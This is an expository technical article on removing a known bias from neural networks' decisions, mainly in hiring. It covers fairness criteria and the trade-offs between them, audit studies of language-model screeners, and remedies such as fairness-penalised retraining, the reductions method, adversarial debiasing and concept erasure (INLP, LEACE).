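# Removing a known bias from a neural network's decisions: changing the model, correcting its outputs, or adding an intermediary

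## What a known bias is and how its removal is judged

Neural networks help to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples, often records of people's past decisions, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. If those people favoured one group, the network may learn to favour it too. Courts have begun to take up such cases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

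A *known bias* is a measured dependence of a model's decisions on a named attribute, where the model's operator has judged that dependence unacceptable. The attribute is called the *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or gender on which decisions should not wrongly depend. An untested suspicion is not a known bias, and neither is a measured gap that the operator has investigated and can justify.

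### From an application to a decision

Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) describes the neuron, the basic unit of a network, as a mathematical function with several inputs and one output. Each input has a weight that sets how much it counts. Another number, called the neuron's bias, shifts the output up or down and has nothing to do with discrimination. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm repeatedly feeds in examples with known answers and, whenever the output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

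An employer might use a neural network to screen job applications. Software first turns the application, X, into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms the list it receives into a new list, which is that layer's *representation* of the applicant. The numbers in a representation are called activations. The last layer outputs a single score, S, and a higher score means that the applicant is more likely to be qualified. The employer picks a threshold t and accepts everyone with S > t. Lowering the threshold lets in more of the qualified applicants and also more of the unqualified ones. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is also a neural network, but it produces text, so an employer has to ask it for a yes or no, or for a rating from 1 to 5 that serves as the score.

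An operator can intervene along this route in three ways. The first is to change the network itself. Engineers can retrain it, erase information about the protected attribute from a representation, or edit the weights or activations directly. The second is *post-processing*, which changes a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model, using a new threshold, a second model, a monitor or a human reviewer. The third is to add an *intermediary component*, a new part before, inside or after the model through which information must pass. Examples are a filter that strips names from applications, a small module between two layers, or a fixed list of named criteria on which the final score must be based.

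The research literature mostly sorts remedies by timing instead. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual scheme, in which pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the predictions afterwards. An earlier survey it cites counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. The scheme is a bit awkward for someone who already has a biased network. Cleaned data do nothing until someone retrains the network, so pre-processing is in effect another way of changing it, and a filter in front of a finished model has no obvious place in the scheme.

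An intermediary component is also called a mediator, which can cause confusion because in causal analysis a mediator is any variable on the path from a cause to an effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration: a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their health, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin. The paper applies the same analysis to the internal parts of GPT-2, an early language model. Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift from "she" to "he" ran through particular neurons. Nobody had put those neurons there to fix anything, whereas an engineer builds and installs an intermediary component for that purpose. Once installed, the component lies on the causal path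 from application to decision, so it is also a mediator in the causal sense, but most causal mediators are not intermediary components.

### How a bias becomes known

In this invented example, an employer uses a network to screen 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and later finds out who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
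| Qualified applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified and accepted | 480 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants accepted) | 56% | 30% |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified accepted) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified accepted) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Precision (share of the accepted who are qualified) | 85.7% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 780 |

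The model gets 1,580 of 2,000 decisions right, but this overall accuracy of 79% does not show whether results differ between the groups.

The simplest check compares selection rates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes two US rules for employers that use this check. New York City's Local Law 144 requires them to publish the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule flags a ratio of 80% or lower. In this example, the ratio is 30/56, about 54%. But a low ratio does not by itself show that the model is at fault. Since 60% of A's applicants are qualified and 40% of B's, a screener that accepted exactly the qualified applicants would have a ratio of two thirds, which the four-fifths rule would also flag. True positive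 rates compare applicants who are at least alike in being qualified. The model accepts 80% of qualified applicants in A and 60% in B.

A gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests instead. In the hiring example, with 50 applicants in each group and the same rates, the model would accept 24 of 30 qualified applicants in A and 12 of 20 in B. The gap of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 13 points, so a conventional test could not distinguish it from chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error would be about 3 points.

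The other route to a known bias is an experiment. Researchers take one application, make versions of it that differ only in the signals of group membership, such as the name or the pronouns, and compare what the decision-maker does with each. Economists have long done this with human employers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the formula for a model. Let h be the model's output, and let T(X,m) and T(X,f) be the application rewritten so that the applicant presents as male or as female. The *audit bias* is

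E[h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))],

where E stands for the average over all applicants. A positive value means that the male-presenting versions do better. Zero means that the rewriting makes no difference on average, though differences in opposite directions could be cancelling out.

The bias a test measures depends on what T rewrites. Isley and colleagues had language models change pronouns, titles, words like "son" and "daughter", gendered occupations such as "waitress" and memberships of fraternities or sororities, and they replaced each name with that of a past applicant from the same country. Gao and colleagues changed only the names. They gave 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes to White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding ones. Its answers differed within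 1,396 pairs, and 953 of those favoured the White name. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. An operator who assumed that the bias in those nine models had the same direction as in GPT-3.5-turbo, and corrected for it, would have widened the gap.

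Comparing groups and running an audit can give different results for the same model. Gaebler and colleagues did both with real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which they had GPT-3.5 rate from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic candidates passed more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White candidates passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, there was hardly any difference. The sample was too small for precise estimates. The audit's results, which covered eight models, were more consistent. The models generally rated female versions of the applications moderately above male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately above White ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow the anti-discrimination guidelines did not change this pattern in its ratings.

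However, an audit can miss some of the ways race and gender affect a model's decisions. A model that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone has zero audit bias for them by construction. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues deleted those signals from the Texas applications, the selection ratios between groups hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. An audit also changes only the group to which an applicant appears to belong. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives a college-admissions example in which race affects schooling, schooling affects test scores, and test scores affect admission. Changing the name on the form doesn't change the test score, so the audit doesn't measure any effect of race that reaches the decision through schooling.

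### Labels, proxies and missing features

A measured bias can have several origins, which require different repairs. *Label bias* is systematic error against a group in the labels a model learns from. If past managers marked down good candidates from group B, a model that predicts the managers' marks perfectly will mark them down too. Label bias also makes the measurement unreliable. If the "qualified applicants" row in the table was based on those same managers' marks, the true positive rates could be equal even though the model treated truly qualified people from different groups unequally.

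A *proxy* is a feature that reveals the protected attribute without naming it, such as a dialect or a job that mostly women hold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that withholding the attribute from a model does not work because of such redundant encodings. Long texts contain many proxies. Isley and colleagues used a standard commercial tool to turn applications to a master's programme into vectors, leaving out the gender field. A simple model distinguished men from women using only these vectors, with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order 99.6% of the time.

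Isley and colleagues prove how labels and proxies jointly affect a model's audit bias. They assume that the labels contain an unearned advantage for men that depends only on gender. The audit bias of a model that learns those labels then equals the audit bias it would have with correct labels, plus the advantage multiplied by a factor. This factor measures how far the rewriting shifts the probability, given the representation, that the applicant is a man. It is 0 if the representation reveals nothing about gender, so the advantage adds nothing to the audit bias, and 1 if the representation reveals gender completely, so the full advantage is added. In their data, the factor was 0.91.

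A model can show audit bias even when every label is right. Suppose that experience in public service matters for a job, that women have more of it, and that the representation fails to capture it. Signs that an applicant is a woman then help to predict the correct label, so training gives them weight. Isley and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own data. A model that learned the admissions officers' scores, with no bias added, rated female-presenting versions 0.64 points higher (±0.56) on a scale from 4 to 20, while models with a broader set of features showed virtually no bias. They suggest that a missing feature may also explain why Amazon's internal hiring tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", a penalty usually attributed to prejudice in the old hiring records. New labels would remove label bias but not a bias caused by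 a missing feature.

### The criteria

Write D = 1 when the model accepts an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant is qualified, and G for the applicant's group. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B).

The vertical bar means "given that". In the hiring example the two sides are 56% and 30%. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could meet this criterion by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. A perfect model also fails the criterion whenever the groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified.

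Their alternative brings in the true outcome. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

*Equalized odds* requires this and equal false positive rates, so the same equation must also hold with Y = 0. The hiring model fails both criteria, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.10. Both differences favour group A, because the model selects its qualified and unqualified members at higher rates.

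An employer who looks only at the people accepted may care more about *predictive parity*, which is equal precision:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Here that is 85.7% against 80%. *Calibration* makes a similar demand of the score, at every value s that it can take:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

Calibration requires that a score of 0.7 mean the same chance of being qualified in every group. A stricter version requires that chance to be 70%. The table contains no scores, but one can treat "accept" and "reject" as a score with two values. Among rejected applicants, 120 of 440 in A (27.3%) and 160 of 700 in B (22.9%) were qualified, so this crude score is not calibrated either.

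All these criteria compare group averages. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced, compares people. Let M(x) be the probabilities of acceptance and rejection that applicant x faces, and let d(x, y) measure how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job. The rule is

distance(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.05 apart on the distance measure d, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most five percentage points. The difficulty is choosing d, which defines how alike any two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it from outside and keep it open to public argument. This limit is also weak on its own, since a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it.

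### Why a model cannot meet them all

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the error rates in one line. With p for the share of a group that is qualified, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1-p) × (1-PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.10, as in the table. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any screener, human or machine. The model cannot change the term p/(1-p), which depends only on the applicants.

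If the operator repairs the model by giving group B the same precision and true positive rate as group A, the equation gives B a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.80, or about 0.09. A's is 0.20, so equalized odds fails. If the operator instead enforces equalized odds by bringing B to A's true positive rate of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.20, the model accepts 320 qualified and 120 unqualified applicants from B. B's precision drops to 72.7%, and its selection rate of 44% is still below A's 56%. Demographic parity at 56% would mean accepting 560 people from B, which has only 400 qualified members, so at least 160 of those accepted would be unqualified. A perfect model would accept 600 people from A and 400 from B, which would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

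COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk label as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova shows that with rates this different, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates of at least one kind.

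Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove the corresponding result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require calibration in the strict sense, the same average score across groups for truly positive members, and the same average score across groups for truly negative members. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning here equal shares of qualified people. They can hold approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

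Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that separate thresholds for each group can equalise selection rates but conflict with individual fairness, because two similar applicants from different groups may receive different decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when admissions policies must satisfy fairness criteria based on causal paths, there is almost always an available alternative that would be preferred by everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, or who values one and is indifferent to the other.

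A claim to have removed a bias can therefore be judged only against a stated criterion. One operator of the hiring model may want to close the 20-point gap in true positive rates, while another may want to close the 26-point gap in selection rates. A remedy that closes one gap can widen another. The equalized-odds repair above, for example, widens the gap in precision from about 6 points to 13. Choosing a criterion also doesn't determine how the gap should be closed. The model would reach equal opportunity if it rejected another 120 qualified applicants from group A and did nothing for group B, an outcome called levelling down.

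## Retraining with a fairness penalty, a constraint or an adversary

An operator who has chosen a fairness criterion and still has the training data can build the criterion into retraining. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. Penalties, constraints and adversaries all change what training lowers. Engineers can start again from random weights or fine-tune the biased network, which means continuing from its current weights.

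### A penalty on the gap

The simplest change adds the measured gap to the loss:

new loss = task loss + λ × gap,

where the operator picks λ, the price of the gap. Suppose the hiring model's task loss is just its error rate, 21%, and the operator penalises the 20-point gap in true positive rates with λ = 0.5. The total is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31. Rejecting another 120 qualified applicants from group A would close the gap and raise the error rate to 27%, for a total of 0.27, so levelling down counts as an improvement. Accepting 80 more qualified and 60 more unqualified applicants from group B would also close the gap, and the total would be 0.20. The penalty is zero either way. Only the task loss favours the second repair, and the network can reach it only if its inputs show which of B's applicants are qualified.

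In practice engineers compute the gap from scores rather than decisions, because training requires a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of decisions jumps whenever someone's score crosses the threshold. They also compute it on small batches, which makes it noisy. For example, a batch of 32 applicants from the hiring data would contain about six qualified members of group B.

A penalty can still work very well. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) uses an equalized-odds penalty to stop outsiders from inferring the make-up of a model's training data. In one experiment, it also cut the equalized-odds gap from about 78% to 4.3% for sex and 5.5% for race. But λ sets how heavily the gap is penalized without limiting its size, so the operator finds out how large a gap remains only after training and may have to try several values.

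### A constraint and the game that enforces it

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) lets the operator set the limit directly. For demographic parity, each group's selection rate must be within a tolerance ε of the overall rate. In the hiring example, the overall rate is 43%, group A's is 13 points higher and group B's is 13 points lower. Because two groups can be on opposite sides of the overall rate, the gap between them can be up to twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. An operator who wants a gap of at most 10 points should therefore set ε to 5 points.

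The method turns this problem into a game between two algorithms. A learner trains classifiers, and an auditor sets a price λ for breaking each constraint. Both act on the same quantity,

L = error rate + sum over constraints of λ × (violation - tolerance),

which the learner lowers and the auditor raises.

The learner applies the auditor's penalties as weights on its training examples. Suppose the auditor sets a penalty of 0.1 on A's excess and 0.1 on B's shortfall. If the two groups are of equal size, accepting anyone from A now adds 0.2 to the learner's loss, and accepting anyone from B subtracts 0.2. This is the same as giving qualified applicants from B and unqualified applicants from A a weight of 1.2, and everyone else a weight of 0.8. If both penalties rise above 0.5, the training label of a qualified applicant from A flips to "reject". The learner trains on the weighted data, the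 auditor measures the new classifier's gaps and raises the penalties for the constraints it still breaks, and the learner trains again. The auditor's update rule is called exponentiated gradient. The game ends when neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its average choice.

The method keeps the classifiers trained along the way. For each applicant, the employer draws one at random and follows its decision, so two identical applications can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of fixed penalty weights and keeps the best single classifier. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they say takes too much computation to be practical.

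They prove that, with high probability, the lottery's error rate on new applicants from the same population is close to the lowest that any lottery over the same family of classifiers could achieve within the constraints. Its gaps exceed the tolerance by at most a small sampling term, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in the group each constraint concerns. For equal opportunity in the hiring example, that group would be the 400 qualified applicants in B, not the full 2,000.

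The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for every set of weights. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression and decision trees. Large networks can fit their training data so closely that a fairness gap removed on that data reappears on new people. *FIFA* (2022) combines the reductions method with a different training loss and reports that fairness carries over to new data better than with the standard loss.

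The method can't enforce calibration or predictive parity. Its constraints can only average decisions over groups fixed in advance, such as qualified applicants from group B, but predictive parity averages over the people the classifier accepts, and that group changes as the classifier changes.

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the game to handle decisions with more than two outcomes and to enforce demographic parity and equalized odds at once, each within a tolerance. Their convergence proof allows the learner to miss the best classifier by some amount in each round and adds that amount to the final bound. They tested the method on ten datasets, seven with more than two outcomes, and report fairness improvements of up to 92%.

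Results on Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, show why the choice of constraint matters. The protected attribute is sex. The equal-opportunity gap here is the difference between men and women in the rate of correct predictions, among either high earners or low earners, whichever is larger.

| Constraint during training | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
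| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
| Both | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |

Enforcing demographic parity removed 90% of the demographic-parity gap but nearly doubled the equal-opportunity gap. Enforcing both constraints reduced both gaps, but the equal-opportunity gap fell by less than it varied between test splits. Accuracy fell only slightly here, but the effect on accuracy varied a lot across other datasets. On a dataset that sorts US communities into several levels of violent crime, enforcing demographic parity cut accuracy from 47.4% to 34.3%. On law school admissions, enforcing equalized odds raised accuracy by two percentage points. The models were again logistic regression and decision trees, so these results are little evidence of how the game behaves with a large neural network.

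### An adversary that predicts the group

Adversarial training was designed for neural networks. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train one model, the predictor, to score applicants and a second, the adversary, to predict an applicant's group from that score. The predictor learns to score applicants accurately while giving the adversary as little information about their group as possible.

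Let L_P be the predictor's loss, L_A the adversary's loss, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights, that is, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step against ∇L_P. Zhang and colleagues move them against

∇L_P - proj(∇L_P) - α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A.

For example, a predictor with two weights might have ∇L_P = (2, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). The first term alone would move the weights in the direction (-2, -1), which would improve the scores but also lower the adversary's loss, because the first weight carries information about the group. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1). The weights then move in the direction (0, -1), which still improves the scores and, to a first approximation, doesn't affect the adversary. With the third term, the full expression is (-α, 1), so the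 weights move in the direction (α, -1). The adversary's loss then rises in proportion to α, and the task loss changes in proportion to 2α - 1, so the step makes the scores worse if α is above 0.5.

The adversary's inputs determine the criterion:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the score.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the score and trains only on qualified applicants.

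In the hiring example, 600 of the 1,000 qualified applicants belong to A, so an adversary that always guesses A is right 60% of the time. If it also sees the decisions, it can guess A for those accepted and B for those rejected, and be right 64% of the time. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.80, A would make up 60% of both the accepted and the rejected, and seeing the decisions would no longer improve the adversary's guesses.

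An adversary given only the score can penalise correct decisions. In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier of cats and dogs trained on photos in which species happens to correlate with fur colour. They prove, for linear models, that a perfect classifier's output depends on fur colour in those photos, but not once the label is taken into account. They therefore condition on the label. Their proof doesn't cover cases where the attribute affects the outcome, which they say are common in algorithmic fairness.

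Zhang and colleagues guarantee that the score contains no information about the group if, once training has settled, the adversary is the best possible predictor of the group from the score and still does no better than someone who knows only the group sizes. To show that training reaches this point, they assume that both models converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights (it has a single valley) and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions. The two models may instead keep adjusting to each other, and an adversary that performs at chance may only have failed to adapt to the predictor's latest changes.

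On the Adult data, even with logistic regression as the predictor, the first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to the intended equalized odds. Raising α gradually while shrinking the step size helped. Accuracy then fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates between men and women were not statistically significant. But most of the gap in true positive rates closed because the model correctly identified fewer high-earning men (1,840 instead of 2,062), while the number of high-earning women it correctly identified barely changed (327 instead of 325).

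Training with an adversary can also introduce a bias that appears when an audit changes only the protected attribute. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the protected attribute and a second feature correlated with it. Ordinary training put a positive weight on both. Training for demographic parity put a negative weight on the attribute, which offset the advantage the second feature gave the same group. Selection rates would then match, but the audit would show a bias against the group the model had previously favoured.

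### Recovering the attribute afterwards

Many engineers attach the adversary to an internal representation instead of the score, hoping to remove the attribute from everything computed later. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary predicted the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where chance was 50% because half the tweets came from each group. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same representations. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary, accuracy was 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

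New classifiers could also recover race from the examples the network had trained on, which ruled out the explanation that it had removed race only from those. Rare words were one likely cause, because a word that occurs only a few times gets few corrections during training and can remain a strong sign of one group. Larger adversaries didn't help on this task, and multiplying the adversary's influence by five stopped the network from learning sentiment at all. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but the network could not be trained with ten.

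An operator can't rely on the adversary's score to show that the representation is free of the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg recommend testing with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. Even if that classifier can predict the attribute, the model's decisions may not depend on it, since later layers may ignore it.

Later researchers tried to strengthen the adversaries. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) adds a loss that pushes several adversaries to use different aspects of the representation, and reports less biased models than with an ordinary group of adversaries. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) suggests a more basic problem with adversarial training, proving that, under certain assumptions, a representation completely free of the attribute is not a stable end point. If the attribute helps with the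 hardest training examples, mixing a little of it back in lowers the task loss without making the adversary any more accurate. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a plain logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training. Other methods calculate directly how to erase the attribute, without using an adversary.

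### Retraining that creates a bias

Penalties, constraints and adversaries act only on the attributes someone has specified. Other effects of retraining can go unnoticed, and evidence from language models suggests they can be large. Developers first train these models to predict ordinary text, then use instruction tuning, which is further training on curated examples of how to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied the hiring decisions of 29 models across 177 occupations. The prompts stated the gender, race and disability status of invented candidates. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

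Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the further training by comparing ten pairs of models, each with a version from before and after it. The training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting effects were only about 2% to 4%. The earlier versions also barely responded to anything in a profile, and the weight on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, race and gender came to matter somewhat more and disability somewhat less, even though the penalty for disabled candidates grew.

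Wang and colleagues link the difference to the training examples. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. The link is suggestive, but they did not retrain a model on rebalanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared. The developers also had not set out to fix a measured hiring bias. For an operator who does, the lesson is to measure attributes outside the original complaint, both before and after retraining.

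### What retraining requires

To retrain the model, the operator needs the training data, a record of each person's group, and permission to change the weights. An employer that rents screening software usually has none of these. The group is needed only during training, so the finished model can make decisions without it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody recorded people's groups. Retraining on the old labels also carries over any bias in them.

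A penalty adds little computing time to one training run, while the reductions method trains a new classifier in every round. Boubekraoui and colleagues measured an increase from about 2 seconds to between 6 and 10 for logistic regression, which hardly matters, but the same multiple would add a lot of computing time for a large network. Training only a small set of added weights reduces the computation. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) does this with a language model that writes summaries. Each training step combines a batch of ordinary examples with a batch balanced across five racial groups, and the adversary trains on the balanced batch.

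Adversarial training also takes skilled supervision. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy" because badly chosen settings quickly make it diverge. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, note more generally that performance often falls after bias mitigation. Retraining can also change any of the network's decisions, including those nobody complained about, so the operator has to repeat the tests of accuracy, group gaps and audit bias that the old network passed.

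## Erasing the protected attribute from the network's representations

Concept erasure removes the protected attribute from a trained network's representations without using an adversary. An engineer feeds the network data about a sample of people whose group membership is known, records the representations at one layer, and calculates a transformation that removes the group information from them. The engineer then inserts this transformation between that layer and the next, and can leave the network's weights unchanged.

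Erasure usually takes place just before the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A weighted sum can use only linear information, so much of the research aims for *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear model can predict the attribute from the representation better than a constant guess.

### From repeated projections to one formula

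Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove the attribute one direction at a time. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group. Its weights form a vector w, and its output depends on a representation x only through the product w·x.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along w. The product is now 0 for everyone, so this classifier can no longer tell people apart.
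3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop once it does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The engineer then retrains the last layer on the projected representations and leaves the rest of the network frozen.

The projection has to be repeated because many directions contain information about the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Before any projection, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. A new classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%. But a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time from the vectors after the final round.

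Another test of INLP used Bias in Bios, a set of about 393,000 online biographies labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession. Using representations from BERT, an early language model, INLP cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095 (a root mean square over the professions). Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. INLP trained 300 classifiers to predict gender and removed the direction each one used, which may also have held useful information.

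One projection can be enough to guard a protected attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction along which the groups' average representations differ. On word vectors, this guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other information less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation.

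One half of the proof assumes that the two groups have equal means. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, so its average output is the same for both groups. By Jensen's inequality, predicting that average for everyone gives a loss no higher than the linear predictor's, for any convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy.

For the other half, suppose that some coordinate has a higher mean in group A than in group B. Adding a tiny positive weight on that coordinate to the best constant guess raises the predicted chance of belonging to A more for A's members than for B's, on average, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. A linear predictor can therefore do better than the constant guess, so the representation isn't linearly guarded.

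Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x - W⁺PW(x - E[X]),

where E[X] is the average representation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates until all have equal variance and none are correlated. P is a projection that keeps only the part of the whitened representation lying along the direction in which the groups' means differ. W⁺ converts this part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from x.

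Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between coordinates. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.5, with the groups' means differing only in the first number. Zeroing the first number would turn an applicant at (2, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE instead replaces the first number with the best linear prediction from the second, which produces (0.5, 1). The second number has the same mean in both groups, so the prediction does too. The average squared change is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with zeroing.

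On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid most of the fairness gain, even though a linear classifier still could not recover the protected attribute from the representations.

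### Equal averages, unequal decisions

A nonlinear classifier can sometimes recover the protected attribute even when both groups have the same mean representation. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is -2 or +2 with equal probability for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE would change nothing. Yet the rule "absolute value above 1" identifies everyone's group correctly. Two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value, so later layers may be able to recover an attribute that was erased in the middle of a network.

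Linear scores can also treat the groups differently. If the employer uses the coordinate as the score and accepts everyone above 1, it accepts half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. If the groups were the same size, using this cut-off to guess a person's group would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the share of correct guesses is not a convex loss.

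*LEACE* lists "statistical parity" of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness. Here the term means only that a classifier's average score is the same for each group. As the example shows, decisions made by applying a cut-off to those scores can still violate demographic parity. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that INLP may correlate with demographic parity but is not designed to ensure it.

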